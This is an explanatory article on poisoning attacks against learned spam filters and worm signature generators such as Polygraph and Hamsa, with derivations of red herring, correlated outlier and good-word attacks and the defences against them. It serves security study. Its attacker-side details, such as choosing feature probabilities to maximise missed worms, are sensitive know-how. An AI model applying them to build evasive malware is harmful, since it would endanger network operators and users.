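# Poisoning the training data of spam filters and worm detectors

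## How spam filters and worm detectors learn from what attackers send

A spam filter decides which incoming emails to deliver and which to block. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a worm detector searches network traffic for the data a worm sends when it breaks into a server. Experts can write the rules for either by hand, but spammers keep rewording their messages, and in 2005 a hand-written rule for a new worm typically became available hours or days after the worm appeared. So both fields turned to machine learning, in which an algorithm called a learner takes examples already labelled malicious or harmless and produces a classifier that labels new items.

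The malicious examples come from spammers and worm authors. An attacker who expects a message to become training data can write it so that the resulting classifier blocks legitimate items or lets malicious ones through. Researchers call this poisoning the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated rules for recognising worms, and the first on spam filters to 2008.

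### From arrival to filter

*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes a training pipeline that fits both spam filters and worm detectors. An email advertising cheap pills, for example, arrives without a label, so something has to decide whether it is spam before the learner can train on it. The paper calls whatever makes this decision the initial classifier. For email, this is usually the recipient, who presses a button. The advert then goes into the suspicious pool, the collection of training samples labelled malicious. If the recipient had filed it as ordinary mail, it would have gone into the innocuous pool. The learner compares the two pools token by token, considering only whether each token is present or absent, and produces the classifier that filters later mail. A token is a word or, in network traffic, any contiguous string of bytes. Worm samples are processed the same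 way, except that each sample is a flow, the reassembled data of one network connection.

It makes sense to use one classifier to build another when the first is unfit for everyday use. A person can identify spam by reading every message, but someone who has to do that gains nothing from a filter. For network attacks, a tool named TaintCheck recognised break-ins very reliably by tracing whether incoming data ended up controlling a server's execution, but it slowed an Apache web server about tenfold on small pages. Faster methods make more mistakes. For example, a monitor that treats all traffic from a machine as suspicious if it opens too many connections per second will flag some harmless machines.

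Human labels can also be wrong. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and suspected that some users mislabelled mail by accident or out of malice, or disagreed about what spam is. Some filters label their training mail automatically. By default, SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, trains its learner on mail that scores below 0.1 on its other rules as legitimate, and on high-scoring mail as spam. The score excludes the learner's own output, so the learner does not train on its own classifications. But the other rules are public, and a sender can test a message against them before sending it.

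A classifier can make two kinds of error. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 600 of them spam and 400 legitimate, and the filter blocks 570 of the spam messages and 4 of the legitimate ones. The 4 blocked legitimate messages are false positives, a rate of 4 in 400, or 1 percent. The 30 spam messages that got through are false negatives, a rate of 30 in 600, or 5 percent. Most filters compute a score for each message and block those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Losing a job offer is usually worse than reading an advert, so designers tend to fix a tolerable false positive rate and accept the resulting false negatives.

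Spam changes, so the learner has to retrain on new mail, and each round gives the attacker another chance to influence what it learns. Newsome and colleagues assumed, in the defender's favour, that the learner keeps every sample, so it builds a classifier from 10 worm samples and, when 10 more arrive, builds a new one from all 20. If it used only the latest 10, it might never reach a correct classifier, because the attacker could change the pattern with every batch. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) added in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that an attacker who gradually shifts a continuously trained classifier may be hard to notice.

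### Worms that change their bytes

A polymorphic worm looks different on every infection attempt. It encrypts its main code with a new key each time, leaving only a short decryption routine unencrypted, and it scrambles that routine too. By 2005, software libraries for this were easy to get, and virus authors used them routinely, but worm authors mostly had not. Several automatic detectors at the time searched for a single string of bytes found in every sample of a worm but not in harmless traffic, and a polymorphic worm might not contain such a string.

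A worm's author can't vary every byte of the worm, and *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) describes a detector based on the parts that must stay fixed. A virus is a file that somebody runs, so its author can re-encode every byte as long as the program still works, but a worm has to exploit a flaw in someone else's server, and that flaw determines part of the message. The server reaches the faulty code only if the request parses in a certain way. An exploit against the Apache web server, for instance, had to contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1" and two "Host:" fields. Most exploits also overwrite an address in the server's memory to redirect execution to the attacker's code, and only a few values work. The worm CodeRed jumped to its code through an instruction in a common Windows library, and only six addresses would have worked across the first two releases of Windows 2000.

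Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen known vulnerabilities and found such fixed content in nearly all of them, though they don't claim that every vulnerability has it. In their 2006 paper, they call these necessary features, meaning features a malicious sample cannot work without. Spam has necessary features too, since an advert must still entice the reader, but there are many more ways to phrase an advert than to hijack a server.

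A single fixed piece of a worm is poor evidence of an attack. The longest string shared by all samples of the Apache worm also appeared in 92.5 percent of flows in harmless web traffic from a research laboratory. Polygraph therefore combined several of these pieces, called tokens, into a signature, the rule that a network filter uses to recognise a worm. It watched traffic at the edge of a network, used an initial classifier to sort flows into the two pools, and generated signatures from them. It could produce several types of signature, including one that also checked the order of tokens. Later attacks exploited the conjunction and Bayes types most.

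### Two ways to learn a signature

A conjunction learner keeps every token that all the suspicious samples share, and its signature matches an item only if all of those tokens are present. Let ADDR stand for the overwritten address, and k7 and p2 for scraps of random filler. Three worm samples arrive:

- GET, Host:, ADDR, k7
- GET, Host:, ADDR, k7
- GET, Host:, ADDR, p2

After two samples the signature requires GET, Host:, ADDR and k7, so it misses any copy of the worm without k7. The third sample removes k7 and leaves the right signature. The Polygraph experiments had a similar result, in which signatures learned from two samples missed every further worm and those learned from three or more missed none. The conjunction signature for the Apache worm also matched 0.0024 percent of harmless flows, or about 3 of the 125,301 in the test traffic. As long as the learner treats the pool as one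 group, a new sample can only remove tokens from the signature. A harmless flow in the suspicious pool can therefore remove tokens needed to identify the worm, so Polygraph grouped similar samples before learning.

A naive Bayes learner weighs tokens instead of demanding them. For each token it divides the share of suspicious samples that contain it by the share of innocuous samples that do. It then multiplies these ratios for the tokens present in a new item, and the product is the item's Bayes score. Multiplication is strictly correct only if tokens occur independently of one another, hence "naive". With 100 training messages in each pool, the numbers might look like this:

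| Token | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| cheap | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| meeting | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |

An advert with "pills" and "cheap" scores 120, and a message with only "cheap" scores 3. If the threshold is 50, the filter blocks the advert and lets the message through.

Polygraph's version discarded tokens like "meeting" that were more common in harmless samples, and set the threshold so that at most 0.001 percent of the innocuous pool would exceed it. Since no single token has to be present, stray filler did little harm. Bayes signatures also kept working until more than 80 percent of the suspicious pool was misfiled harmless traffic. However, the test drew the misfiled flows at random from ordinary traffic, whereas an attacker would choose them.

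### Poisoning a filter and slipping past it

Suppose the pill spammer adds the word "meeting" to the advert, and the filter, like most spam filters, counts harmless words in a message's favour. The score drops from 120 to 12 and the message gets through. The spammer has found a message that the filter misjudges, without changing the filter. Lowd and Meek called this a good word attack. Against the two types of filter they tested, a spammer with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could learn from test messages needed only about 30.

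Now suppose the spammer instead poisons the training data by sending 100 other adverts that all contain "meeting" and neither of the other two words, and the recipients mark them as spam. Of the 200 spam messages in the suspicious pool, 102 now contain "meeting", and its ratio rises from 0.1 to 2.55. A colleague's note about a cheap meeting room, which used to score 0.3, now scores 3.8. The extra spam also halves the ratios of "pills" and "cheap", so the original pill advert's score falls to 30 and it passes without any good words.

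In practice, evasion and poisoning overlap. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. They attributed this to the many spammers who already padded their mail that way, whose messages had ended up in the training data and changed the filter. The only effective defence they found also relied on the filter learning from attackers' messages. Under one of their good word attacks, a naive Bayes filter blocked 63 percent less spam, and retraining it on attacked messages restored the original level. A defender who stops retraining for fear of poisoning gives up this defence.

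Barreno and colleagues introduced the standard names for these differences in 2006, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues refined them in *The security of machine learning* (2010). A causative attack changes what the classifier learns by influencing its training data, as the 100 adverts do. An exploratory attack leaves the training data alone and looks for inputs that the finished classifier gets wrong, as the single advert with "meeting" does. Biggio and Roli note in *Wild Patterns* (2018) that the more common terms today are poisoning and evasion.

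Attacks also differ in the kind of error they are meant to cause. An integrity attack is meant to cause false negatives. In one example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks at words one by one cannot tell the two apart, and after training on the harmless message it may let the spam through. This works only if the filter retrains in time, and it would probably fail for words as incriminating as "Viagra". An availability attack is meant to cause false positives. The attacker fills spam with the vocabulary of ordinary correspondence until the filter blocks ordinary correspondence too. In the 2006 version of their taxonomy, Barreno and colleagues defined availability attacks more broadly, as causing so many errors of both kinds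 that the system becomes unusable.

The remaining distinction is scope. A targeted attack aims at particular messages, such as a competitor's bid that the attacker wants blocked. An indiscriminate attack aims to reduce the classifier's accuracy in general, for example by making it block most of the inbox. Barreno and colleagues treat scope as a spectrum that varies independently of the other two distinctions. NIST links the distinctions more closely. In its account, availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all samples, while targeted poisoning violates integrity on a few. Older and newer papers can therefore classify the same attack differently.

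### What the attacker can put into the pools

One of the three capabilities that Newsome and colleagues listed for attackers in causative attacks is adding features to malicious samples. A worm or spam message has plenty of room beyond its necessary features, and the attacker can fill it with spurious features, which are tokens that serve only to mislead the learner.

The attacker may also be able to get harmless samples into the suspicious pool by fooling the initial classifier. For example, if a monitor flags any machine that scans the network, the attacker can scan the network from one machine and then send harmless requests from it.

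Finally, the attacker may get samples into the innocuous pool, so that the tokens of a planned worm look like normal traffic. The 2005 Polygraph paper describes this attack and suggests building the pool from traffic about a month old, but an attacker can get around this by sending the samples that far ahead of the worm.

When the last two capabilities rely on mislabelled samples, the attacker has to fool the initial classifier. Roberto Perdisci and colleagues, who published attacks on Polygraph in the same year as *Paragraph*, did this with crafted harmless flows that the system classified as worms. A defender can prevent such attacks with a sound initial classifier such as TaintCheck. Adding features to genuine worms requires no labelling error. Newsome and colleagues called an attacker who uses only this method a delusive adversary, because the training samples mislead the learner even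 though they are all correctly labelled. The 100 adverts in the toy example were of this kind, since recipients correctly labelled them as spam.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies the idea beyond the systems of 2006, to deep neural networks. It uses "delusive" for attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled training examples, and notes that having experts check the labels gives no protection against them. NIST's closest term is clean-label poisoning, where the attacker controls the samples but not their labels. Its example is malware that attackers submit to a threat-intelligence platform, which labels the files using antivirus signatures or other external means. The terms differ slightly because an attacker who doesn't control the labels might still trick the labeller into assigning a wrong one, which a delusive attack by definition excludes.

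Newsome and colleagues divided the attacks into two types. In a red herring attack, the attacker puts spurious features into malicious samples until the classifier depends on them, then leaves them out of later samples. In an inseparability attack, the attacker gives malicious samples so many features of harmless ones that the learner can't find a classifier with both few false positives and few false negatives.

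## False features that make worm signatures too narrow

A conjunction learner cannot distinguish tokens a worm needs from tokens it merely carries. In the three-sample example above, the filler token k7 got into the signature by chance, and the third sample removed it. In a red herring attack, the attacker deliberately gets hundreds of such tokens into the signature.

Newsome and colleagues described this danger when they introduced Polygraph in 2005, and tested a milder, related problem. They restricted each of about 900 freely variable bytes in the Apache worm to two values, so that the same short strings kept recurring by coincidence. The conjunction learner then needed more samples than before to produce a general enough signature. In 2006 they devised two stronger attacks that use only genuine, correctly labelled worms. Neither works against Polygraph's Bayes learner, which doesn't require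 any particular token to be present and sets its threshold using harmless traffic.

### Features that appear most of the time

In the randomized red herring attack, the attacker chooses α spurious features, and each copy of the worm includes each feature independently with probability p. If α = 400 and p = 0.995, most of the features will have appeared in every sample after a few dozen samples, so the signature requires them. But each new worm omits two of the 400 on average, and it escapes detection if even one required feature is missing.

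The false negative rate follows in two steps. A given feature appears in all of the first s samples with probability p^s, so the signature contains α·p^s spurious features on average. A new worm matches only if it contains every one of them, which happens with probability p raised to that number. Hence:

false negative rate after s samples = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

Suppose there are α = 400 spurious features, each appearing in a given worm with probability p = 0.995, and the signature keeps every feature found in all s = 100 training samples. Each spurious feature has a p^s chance of entering the signature, or about 0.606, so about 242 of them do. The chance that a new worm has all 242 is 0.995^242, or about 30 percent, so about 70 percent of new worms escape detection.

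This derivation assumes that the number of spurious features in the signature always equals its mean, but the number varies between sets of samples. The exact calculation considers each feature separately. A feature causes a miss if it was in all s samples and is absent from the new worm. This happens with probability p^s(1 − p). The new worm matches if none of the α features causes a miss, so the false negative rate is 1 − (1 − p^s(1 − p))^α. In the example, both formulas give 70.3 percent.

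For 400 features, the first formula gives these false negative rates:

| Worm samples | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 14% |

A low p makes the early signatures useless, but the learner soon receives a sample that lacks a given feature and stops requiring that feature. Raising p keeps the features in the signature for much longer, but it also makes each new worm more likely to contain them all.

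The attacker therefore has to decide how many samples the attack should withstand. For a given s, the false negative rate is highest where −p^s·ln p is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives s·ln p + 1 = 0, so the best value is p = e^(−1/s). At that value, a fraction 1/e of the spurious features is still in the signature after s samples, and the false negative rate is 1 − e^(−α/(e·s)). With 100 samples and 400 spurious features, the best p is 0.990, about 147 of the features remain, and 77 percent of new worms escape. Keeping the same rate after twice as many samples requires twice as many spurious features.

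Newsome and colleagues used p = 0.999 as the best choice for 500 samples, but their formula gives 0.998 for 500 samples and 0.999 for 1,000. The error makes little difference, since 22 percent of worms escape after 500 samples with p = 0.999 and 25 percent with p = 0.998.

They also ran the attack on Polygraph itself. They took a real exploit for ATPhttpd, a small web server. The exploit needs 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer, and they divided this padding into 400 two-byte features. Each position had its own fixed value, which the feature there held with probability p. Otherwise it held a random value. Random bytes stood in for the worm's encrypted code. For each measurement, they generated s worms, trained the conjunction learner on them, and tested the signature on 1,000 new worms. The measured rates for p = 0.9 and p = 0.995 agreed with the formula.

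The test shows that the implemented learner's behavior matches the mathematical prediction when it receives these samples, but it didn't involve a live network or a spreading worm. However, 400 features is a modest number. The exploit needed the 800 bytes anyway, and a worm author could add more HTTP headers just to hold more features.

### Features that disappear one at a time

At p = 1 the randomized attack has no effect, because every worm contains all the features that the signature requires. The dropped red herring attack also starts with worms that contain all these features, and then changes them.

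Suppose the worm needs GET, Host: and ADDR, and every copy also carries the spurious features r1, r2 and r3. The first signature requires all six tokens. Once it is in use, the attacker stops including r1, and every new copy gets through. Eventually one reaches a monitored address, and the learner issues a new signature without r1. The attacker repeats this with r2 and then r3, after which the signature contains only the three tokens the worm needs.

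Newsome and colleagues analysed the case where the learner updates its signature after every sample and the attacker drops the next false feature at the same instant. The false negative rate is then 100 percent until the learner has collected α samples, where α is the number of false features, and zero afterwards. With 400 false features, the first 399 samples produce no usable signature.

The attack is stronger than the randomized one, but the attacker has to find out when a signature that matches the current worms has come into use. The timing doesn't have to be exact, because dropping a feature late does the attacker little harm, though dropping it too early wastes it. The randomized attack doesn't require this information, because the attacker sets p once, before releasing the worm, and each copy then acts independently.

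Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues, who described a later signature generator in *LISABETH*, pointed out that attackers who use different false features without coordinating undo each other's work. If half the samples contain one set of features and half contain another, no false feature is common to all of them. They also proposed a filter that passes on only a few samples from each source address, so that a single infected machine could not dominate the suspicious pool, and argued that this would stop the dropped attack. They did not test that claim, because all their simulated worms came from one address and they had to switch the filter off.

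The filter would do little against a worm whose copies all carry the same list of features and drop them in the same order. Even samples from a thousand machines would still share the false features. Discarding samples could even help the attacker, since the learner has to collect 400 of them before the false features run out.

### How far the worm gets

A signature that arrives after 400 samples is useful only if the worm hasn't already infected most of its targets. To estimate the damage, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that picks addresses at random from all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) internet addresses. One million of these belong to vulnerable machines, and the learner monitors 1,000 addresses. Whenever the worm contacts a monitored address, the learner gains a sample and instantly replaces the signature everywhere.

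Write V for the number of vulnerable machines, L for the number of monitored addresses and N for the number of all addresses. On average the worm makes N/L contact attempts, about 4.3 million, between one sample and the next. Each attempt reaches a particular machine with probability 1/N, and passes the filter with probability F, the current false negative rate. Let U[s] be the expected number of vulnerable machines still uninfected after s samples, starting from U[0] = V. A machine stays uninfected only if all N/L attempts fail to infect it, so:

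U[s] = U[s−1]·(1 − F[s−1]/N)^(N/L)

The worm's speed does not appear in the formula because a worm that contacts twice as many addresses per second both infects machines and delivers samples to the learner twice as fast.

While the filter stops nothing, F is 1 and the number of infected machines after s samples is V(1 − e^(−s/L)). The authors assumed that the learner needs five samples of an ordinary polymorphic worm without red herrings. By then the worm has infected about 4,990 machines, or 0.499 percent of the vulnerable ones. (The paper misprints this as .0499 percent but gives .5 percent elsewhere.) Under the dropped attack with 400 features, the filter stops nothing until the 400th sample, and by then the worm has infected about 330,000 machines, or 33 percent.

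The randomized attack with p = 0.999 comes close, at 305,000. The same recurrence gives about 23 percent of machines for p = 0.995 and 4 percent for p = 0.9. Although p = 0.9 produces the worst signatures at the start, it does by far the least damage overall.

The best randomized attack does nearly as well as the dropped one but doesn't exceed it, because the number of spurious features limits both. A worm that gets past the current signature must lack at least one feature that the signature requires. If that worm reaches a monitored address, the learner permanently removes that feature. With 400 spurious features, at most 400 evading samples can therefore reach the learner, however the attacker uses the features.

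The share of vulnerable machines infected then depends mainly on the ratio of spurious features to monitored addresses. If the learner monitored 10,000 addresses instead of 1,000, the dropped attack would infect about 4 percent of the vulnerable machines. The attacker could raise that share back to 33 percent by using 4,000 features, which would take up 8,000 bytes at two bytes each. The 33 percent figure is best read as an example for one pair of settings.

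Several assumptions in the model favour the defender. Every monitored address recognises the worm without error, new signatures reach every filter at once, and all vulnerable machines are behind filters. The modelled worm also wastes effort by contacting machines it has already infected. A well-coordinated worm could try each address only once and leave those most likely to be monitored until last.

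Other assumptions favour the attacker. While the worm spreads, nobody patches vulnerable machines, cleans infected ones or writes a better signature by hand, and no other type of defence hinders it. In the dropped attack, all the infected machines also learn of each new signature immediately and drop the same feature at the same time.

Of these simplifications, instant distribution probably matters most for the dropped attack. The attacker doesn't reveal the next missing feature until the previous update is in use, so the delays add up. If building and distributing each signature took one minute, 400 features would give the worm at least 400 minutes to spread unhindered, which is longer than a fast worm would need.

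*On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) later modelled how quickly a filter must learn to contain a worm. It assumes that the share of worms the filter misses after l samples is (A/(A + l))^k, where A measures how slowly learning starts and k measures how quickly it then improves. Under this assumption, the paper proves that the number of infected machines stays bounded if k is greater than 1 and keeps growing if k is 1 or less. To contain the worm, the share missed must therefore fall faster than in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

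Both red herring attacks delay containment but don't prevent it. Under the randomized attack, misses eventually shrink exponentially, and under the dropped attack they fall to zero. The harm therefore depends on how many machines the worm infects during the delay.

The outcome depends heavily on how soon the learner gets its samples. In most of their examples, Valizadeh and van Dijk assumed that the learner captures one in every 1,000 malicious packets, whereas Newsome and colleagues modeled a learner that captures one in 4.3 million. If the learner in that older model captured one in 1,000, it would have its 400 samples after the worm had infected only about 93 of the million vulnerable machines. Capturing packets at that rate would require monitoring the equivalent of 4.3 million addresses.

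Valizadeh and van Dijk excluded from their model attackers who mislead the learner. They considered these attacks possible in theory, but wrote that worm authors usually keep the same method after release and that nobody had yet observed such an attack in the wild.

### Why grouping the samples does not help

To protect against misfiled harmless flows, Polygraph grouped similar samples into clusters. Each sample began as its own cluster, and Polygraph repeatedly merged the two clusters whose combined signature would match the fewest flows in the innocuous pool. It stopped when any further merger would have produced too many false positives, and issued a signature for each cluster of at least three samples.

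Separating worms with different spurious features into clusters does not weaken the attack and can only make the false negatives worse. Let W be the worm's necessary features, and suppose that one cluster shares W, r1, r2 and r3 while another shares W, r2, r3 and r4. If Polygraph merges the clusters, the signature requires W, r2 and r3. If it keeps them apart, it issues two signatures and the filter blocks a flow that matches either one, but it misses worms that have W, r2 and r3 without r1 or r4, which the merged signature would catch.

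Any worm that matches one of the two separate signatures contains W, r2 and r3, so it would also match the merged signature. But a worm with r2 and r3 and neither r1 nor r4 matches only the merged signature. The best outcome for the defender, and the likely one, is a single cluster containing all the worms, which gives the same signature as no clustering. The same argument applies to the dropped attack.

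Clustering changes which samples the learner compares, but each cluster's signature still requires every token its samples share. A learner that stopped adding tokens once it had enough to tell the worm from ordinary traffic would include fewer spurious ones.

### Hamsa's shorter signatures

*Hamsa*, by Li, Sanghi and colleagues, presented such a learner in May 2006, four months before the paper on red herring attacks appeared. They designed it mainly to be faster than Polygraph and to cope better with harmless flows in the suspicious pool, and its resistance to red herrings was largely a by-product.

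Hamsa builds a signature one token at a time. At each step it considers only tokens that would keep the signature's false positive rate in the innocuous pool below a limit, which becomes stricter with every step (20, 8, 4, 2 and 1 percent in one example). Of these, it adds the one that leaves the signature matching the most flows in the suspicious pool. The basic version stops as soon as the false positive rate is low enough. A refined version scores the signatures of different lengths and picks the best. In the experiments, no signature could exceed 15 tokens before a final refining step.

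Newsome and colleagues reported that, against the randomized attack with 400 features and p = 0.995, Hamsa missed 5 percent of new worms after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70 percent. The difference comes from the length of the signature. About 242 spurious features appear in all 100 samples, so Hamsa cannot distinguish them from the necessary ones by coverage alone and may well choose some. But each one makes the signature miss only about half a percent of new worms. Ten spurious features would produce a false negative rate of about 5 percent, and even 15 would produce only about 7 percent.

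Hamsa's signature refiner would undo this advantage. After the main algorithm chooses a signature, the refiner adds every other token shared by the suspicious flows that match it. This is meant to reduce false positives further without losing any flow in the pool. Under the randomized attack, however, the shared tokens include all 242 spurious features, and adding them would bring the false negative rate back to about 70 percent. The reported 5 percent is presumably for Hamsa without the refiner.

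The dropped attack also becomes harder if Hamsa breaks ties between equally common tokens unpredictably, because the attacker doesn't know which spurious features are in the signature and so doesn't know which to drop. Dropping all the spurious features at once would evade the current signature, but would leave none to drop after the next update.

An attacker who can also place harmless samples in the suspicious pool can influence the order in which Hamsa picks false features by making some more common in the pool than others. Cavallaro and colleagues went further and made 20 false tokens more common in the pool than the worm's real ones. Hamsa built its signature entirely from the false tokens and missed every new worm. Unlike a pure red herring attack, this approach depends on fooling the initial classifier.

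Hamsa also had a mathematical guarantee, which the paper's title calls "provable attack resilience". Suppose the suspicious pool contains 80 worms and 20 misfiled harmless flows, with the same limits as in the example above. At the first step, at least one necessary token is rare enough in normal traffic to qualify, and it covers all 80 worms, so the token Hamsa picks must cover at least 80 flows. At most 20 percent of the harmless flows, or 4, can contain that token, so it covers at least 76 of the worms.

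The same reasoning applies at each later step, with a smaller possible loss each time. The five limits add up to 35 percent, and 35 percent of the 20 harmless samples is 7, so Hamsa's signature misses at most 7 of the 80 worms, or 8.75 percent. In general, if a fraction a of the suspicious pool is real worms, the bound on the share missed is the sum of the limits multiplied by (1 − a)/a. This bound falls to 3.89 percent if a tenth of the pool is harmless, to 1.84 percent if a twentieth is, and to zero if the pool contains only worms.

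The guarantee holds whatever bytes the attacker adds to the worm, but it assumes that the necessary tokens are rare enough in normal traffic and occur there independently of one another, and that the misfiled flows resemble normal traffic. More importantly for red herring attacks, it limits only the share of worms missed within the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't cover worms sent later. In their example with 100 worms and no harmless flows, the signature matches all 100, as the bound requires, and the 5 percent that escape are new worms.

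Li and colleagues had found the same gap in their own experiments, without any deliberate attack. Publicly available tools for disguising malicious code had padded some of their worms with pieces of English words. In one example, about 95 percent of the worms contained the letters "ER". When the pool held only 10 to 50 samples, a fifth of them harmless, "ER" could end up in the signature. Such a signature missed none of the worms in the pool but 5 percent of the 5,000 worms generated for testing.

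They recommended a pool of about 100 samples for unknown worms. This is a sensible precaution against coincidence, since a token that appears in 95 percent of worms has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in all 100 samples. But an attacker can put the token in 99.5 percent of worms, which raises that chance to 61 percent.

Li and colleagues stated that their guarantees require the worms in the pool to be a random sample of all worms in circulation. They noted that this assumption would also make it possible to derive bounds for new worms that depend on the number of samples, but they did not derive them. The randomized attack meets the assumption, so its false negatives decline as samples accumulate. The dropped attack violates it, because the worms sent after each update are designed to differ from those the learner has already received.

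Hamsa limits how many false features enter a signature but can't identify them. To identify them, a defender can run a copy of the vulnerable server and trace which parts of a request cause the break-in. Newsome and colleagues recommended more work on this approach because it would keep features that play no role in the exploit out of the signature. However, every monitoring point has to run the vulnerable software, whereas Polygraph and Hamsa need only a copy of the network traffic. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves that, under common assumptions, an attacker can force a minimum number of mistakes on any learner that relies on byte patterns alone, whichever tokens it chooses.

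## Attacks on Bayesian worm classifiers

Polygraph's Bayes learner sets its threshold using harmless traffic, which protects it from red herrings, but Newsome and colleagues found that this also exposes it to another attack. If worms carry tokens borrowed from legitimate traffic, some of that traffic can score higher than the worms, and collecting more worm samples doesn't help.

### How Polygraph set its threshold

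In the 2005 experiments, the Bayes learner considered as tokens any strings of two or more bytes that occurred in at least 20 percent of the suspicious pool. Because it discarded tokens that were more common in the innocuous pool, an extra token could never lower a sample's score. Newsome and colleagues estimated how often a token occurs in harmless traffic by taking the larger of two figures: the share of innocuous samples that contained it, and a prediction based on how often its bytes occur in traffic of that protocol. Without the prediction, a token missing from the innocuous pool would have had an infinite ratio of suspicious to innocuous frequency.

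The learner then scored both pools and chose the threshold that missed the fewest suspicious samples while keeping the false positive rate at or below the cap, F, of 0.001 percent. The innocuous pool for web traffic held 45,111 flows, so a single false positive would have exceeded the cap. The pool of 500,000 flows to a DNS server, which translates internet names into addresses, could have five false positives. Newsome and colleagues had considered a rule that allowed no false positives, but in some of their examples a few unusual harmless flows would then have made the filter miss every worm.

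To see why the cap stops red herrings, suppose a worm's necessary tokens give it a score of 100,000. The attacker adds three false tokens that each multiply the score by 1,000, raising it to 10^14. No harmless flow contains the false tokens, so they don't change harmless scores or the lowest threshold that respects the cap, say 500. Even if the attacker later drops all three, the worm still scores 100,000 and the filter blocks it.

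A more obvious rule would set the threshold just low enough to catch every sample in the suspicious pool. This minimizes false positives, but in the example it puts the threshold just under 10^14. A worm that drops one false token scores 10^11 and escapes. When such a worm reaches the learner, the threshold falls to about 10^11, and the attacker drops the next token. The cycle repeats, as with the conjunction learner. The randomized attack would do less harm under this rule, since a new worm escapes only if it scores lower than every worm in the pool. After 100 samples, the chance of that is at most about 1 percent.

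The protection depends on choosing the lowest threshold that the cap allows. Polygraph's published description doesn't require this, because several thresholds can miss equally few suspicious samples. Polygraph added the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same classifications as multiplying the ratios. In its signature for the Apache worm, the overwritten address contributed 3.15 and all the other tokens together contributed 0.12, yet the threshold was 1.99. If a threshold above the lowest allowed value rises with the worms' scores, an attacker may still be able to raise it with false tokens.

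### The correlated outlier attack

The argument against red herrings also assumes that the false tokens never occur in legitimate traffic. In the correlated outlier attack, the attacker chooses tokens that do. Newsome and colleagues suggest looking for a type of request that makes up a small but significant share of legitimate traffic, such as 5 percent, and contains a few tokens that other requests rarely contain. Each worm carries a random selection of these tokens, but never all of them. Legitimate requests of this type contain the whole set, so they have more of the tokens that the learner now associates with worms than any worm does.

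Write α for the number of spurious features and β for the fraction of them in each worm. Let q be the share of innocuous samples that contain any given spurious feature, and w the corresponding share for the worm's necessary features taken together. A spurious feature then has the ratio β/q. The necessary features are in every worm, so their ratio is 1/w. Multiplying the ratios gives:

score of a legitimate sample with all α features = (β/q)^α

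score of a worm = (β/q)^(βα) · 1/w

The legitimate sample scores at least as high as the worm if:

(β/q)^(α − βα) ≥ 1/w

The attack also requires q to be smaller than β, because otherwise the learner discards the spurious features. These two conditions are a rearrangement of the paper's Theorem 5.

Suppose there are ten spurious features, each worm carries three of them, each feature occurs in 5 percent of innocuous samples, and the necessary features occur in 1 of 100,000 innocuous samples. Each spurious feature has a ratio of 0.3/0.05, or 6. An innocuous sample with all ten scores 6^10, or about 60 million. A worm scores 6^3 for its spurious features times 100,000 for the necessary ones, or about 22 million. If the necessary features occurred in only one of a million innocuous samples, the worm would score 216 million and the attack would fail. The two scores are equal when the necessary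 features occur in about 1 of 280,000 innocuous samples.

A larger β makes each spurious feature stronger evidence of a worm, but it also means that each worm contains more of them. The attack needs these features to raise the legitimate sample's score relative to the worm's by a factor of at least 100,000. In this example the factor is 6^7, or about 280,000, but it would be only 18 with nine features in each worm and 512 with one.

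The attack exploits the "naive" assumption that tokens occur independently. Ten independent features that each appear in 5 percent of samples would occur together in about one of 10 trillion, so the learner treats the full set as overwhelming evidence of a worm. But a learner that counted the combination directly would find it in 5 percent of legitimate traffic and in no worms. Newsome and colleagues thought that the attack might also work on Bayes learners without the independence assumption, depending on how they were built, but such learners need far more training data and were less common.

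### Blocking legitimate traffic or missing every worm

No threshold in the example gives a useful filter:

| Threshold | Worms | Legitimate requests with all ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Below 22 million | Blocked | Blocked |
| Between 22 and 60 million | Missed | Blocked |
| Above 60 million | Missed | Delivered |

Collecting more samples doesn't change this, because each spurious feature still occurs in 30 percent of the worms. This attack can continue indefinitely, unlike a red herring attack, which ends when the false features run out.

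The attack can be an integrity or an availability attack, depending on the defender. Most sites would let the worms through rather than block 5 percent of their legitimate traffic. If a site accepted the false positives, the attacker could choose which type of request the filter blocks by choosing the features.

Polygraph's rule makes the decision automatically. According to the paper, the filter will miss every worm if P(S|−)/P(S|+) ≥ F, where S is the full set of spurious features and the two terms are its frequencies in the innocuous and suspicious pools. That condition doesn't follow from the rule. If we calculate the ratio as in the derivation above, it is the reciprocal of the legitimate sample's score, about 1 in 60 million. This is far below the cap of 1 in 100,000, so under the paper's condition the filter would accept the false positives and keep catching worms.

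The rule limits how many innocuous samples can exceed the threshold, regardless of how far they exceed it. A sample with nine of the ten features scores about 10 million, less than the worm, so only innocuous samples with all ten can force the threshold too high to catch the worm. If the features always occur together, these samples make up 5 percent of the innocuous pool, which is 5,000 times what the cap allows. The threshold therefore has to rise above their score, and the filter misses every worm. The correct condition is that the share of innocuous samples containing all the features exceeds F.

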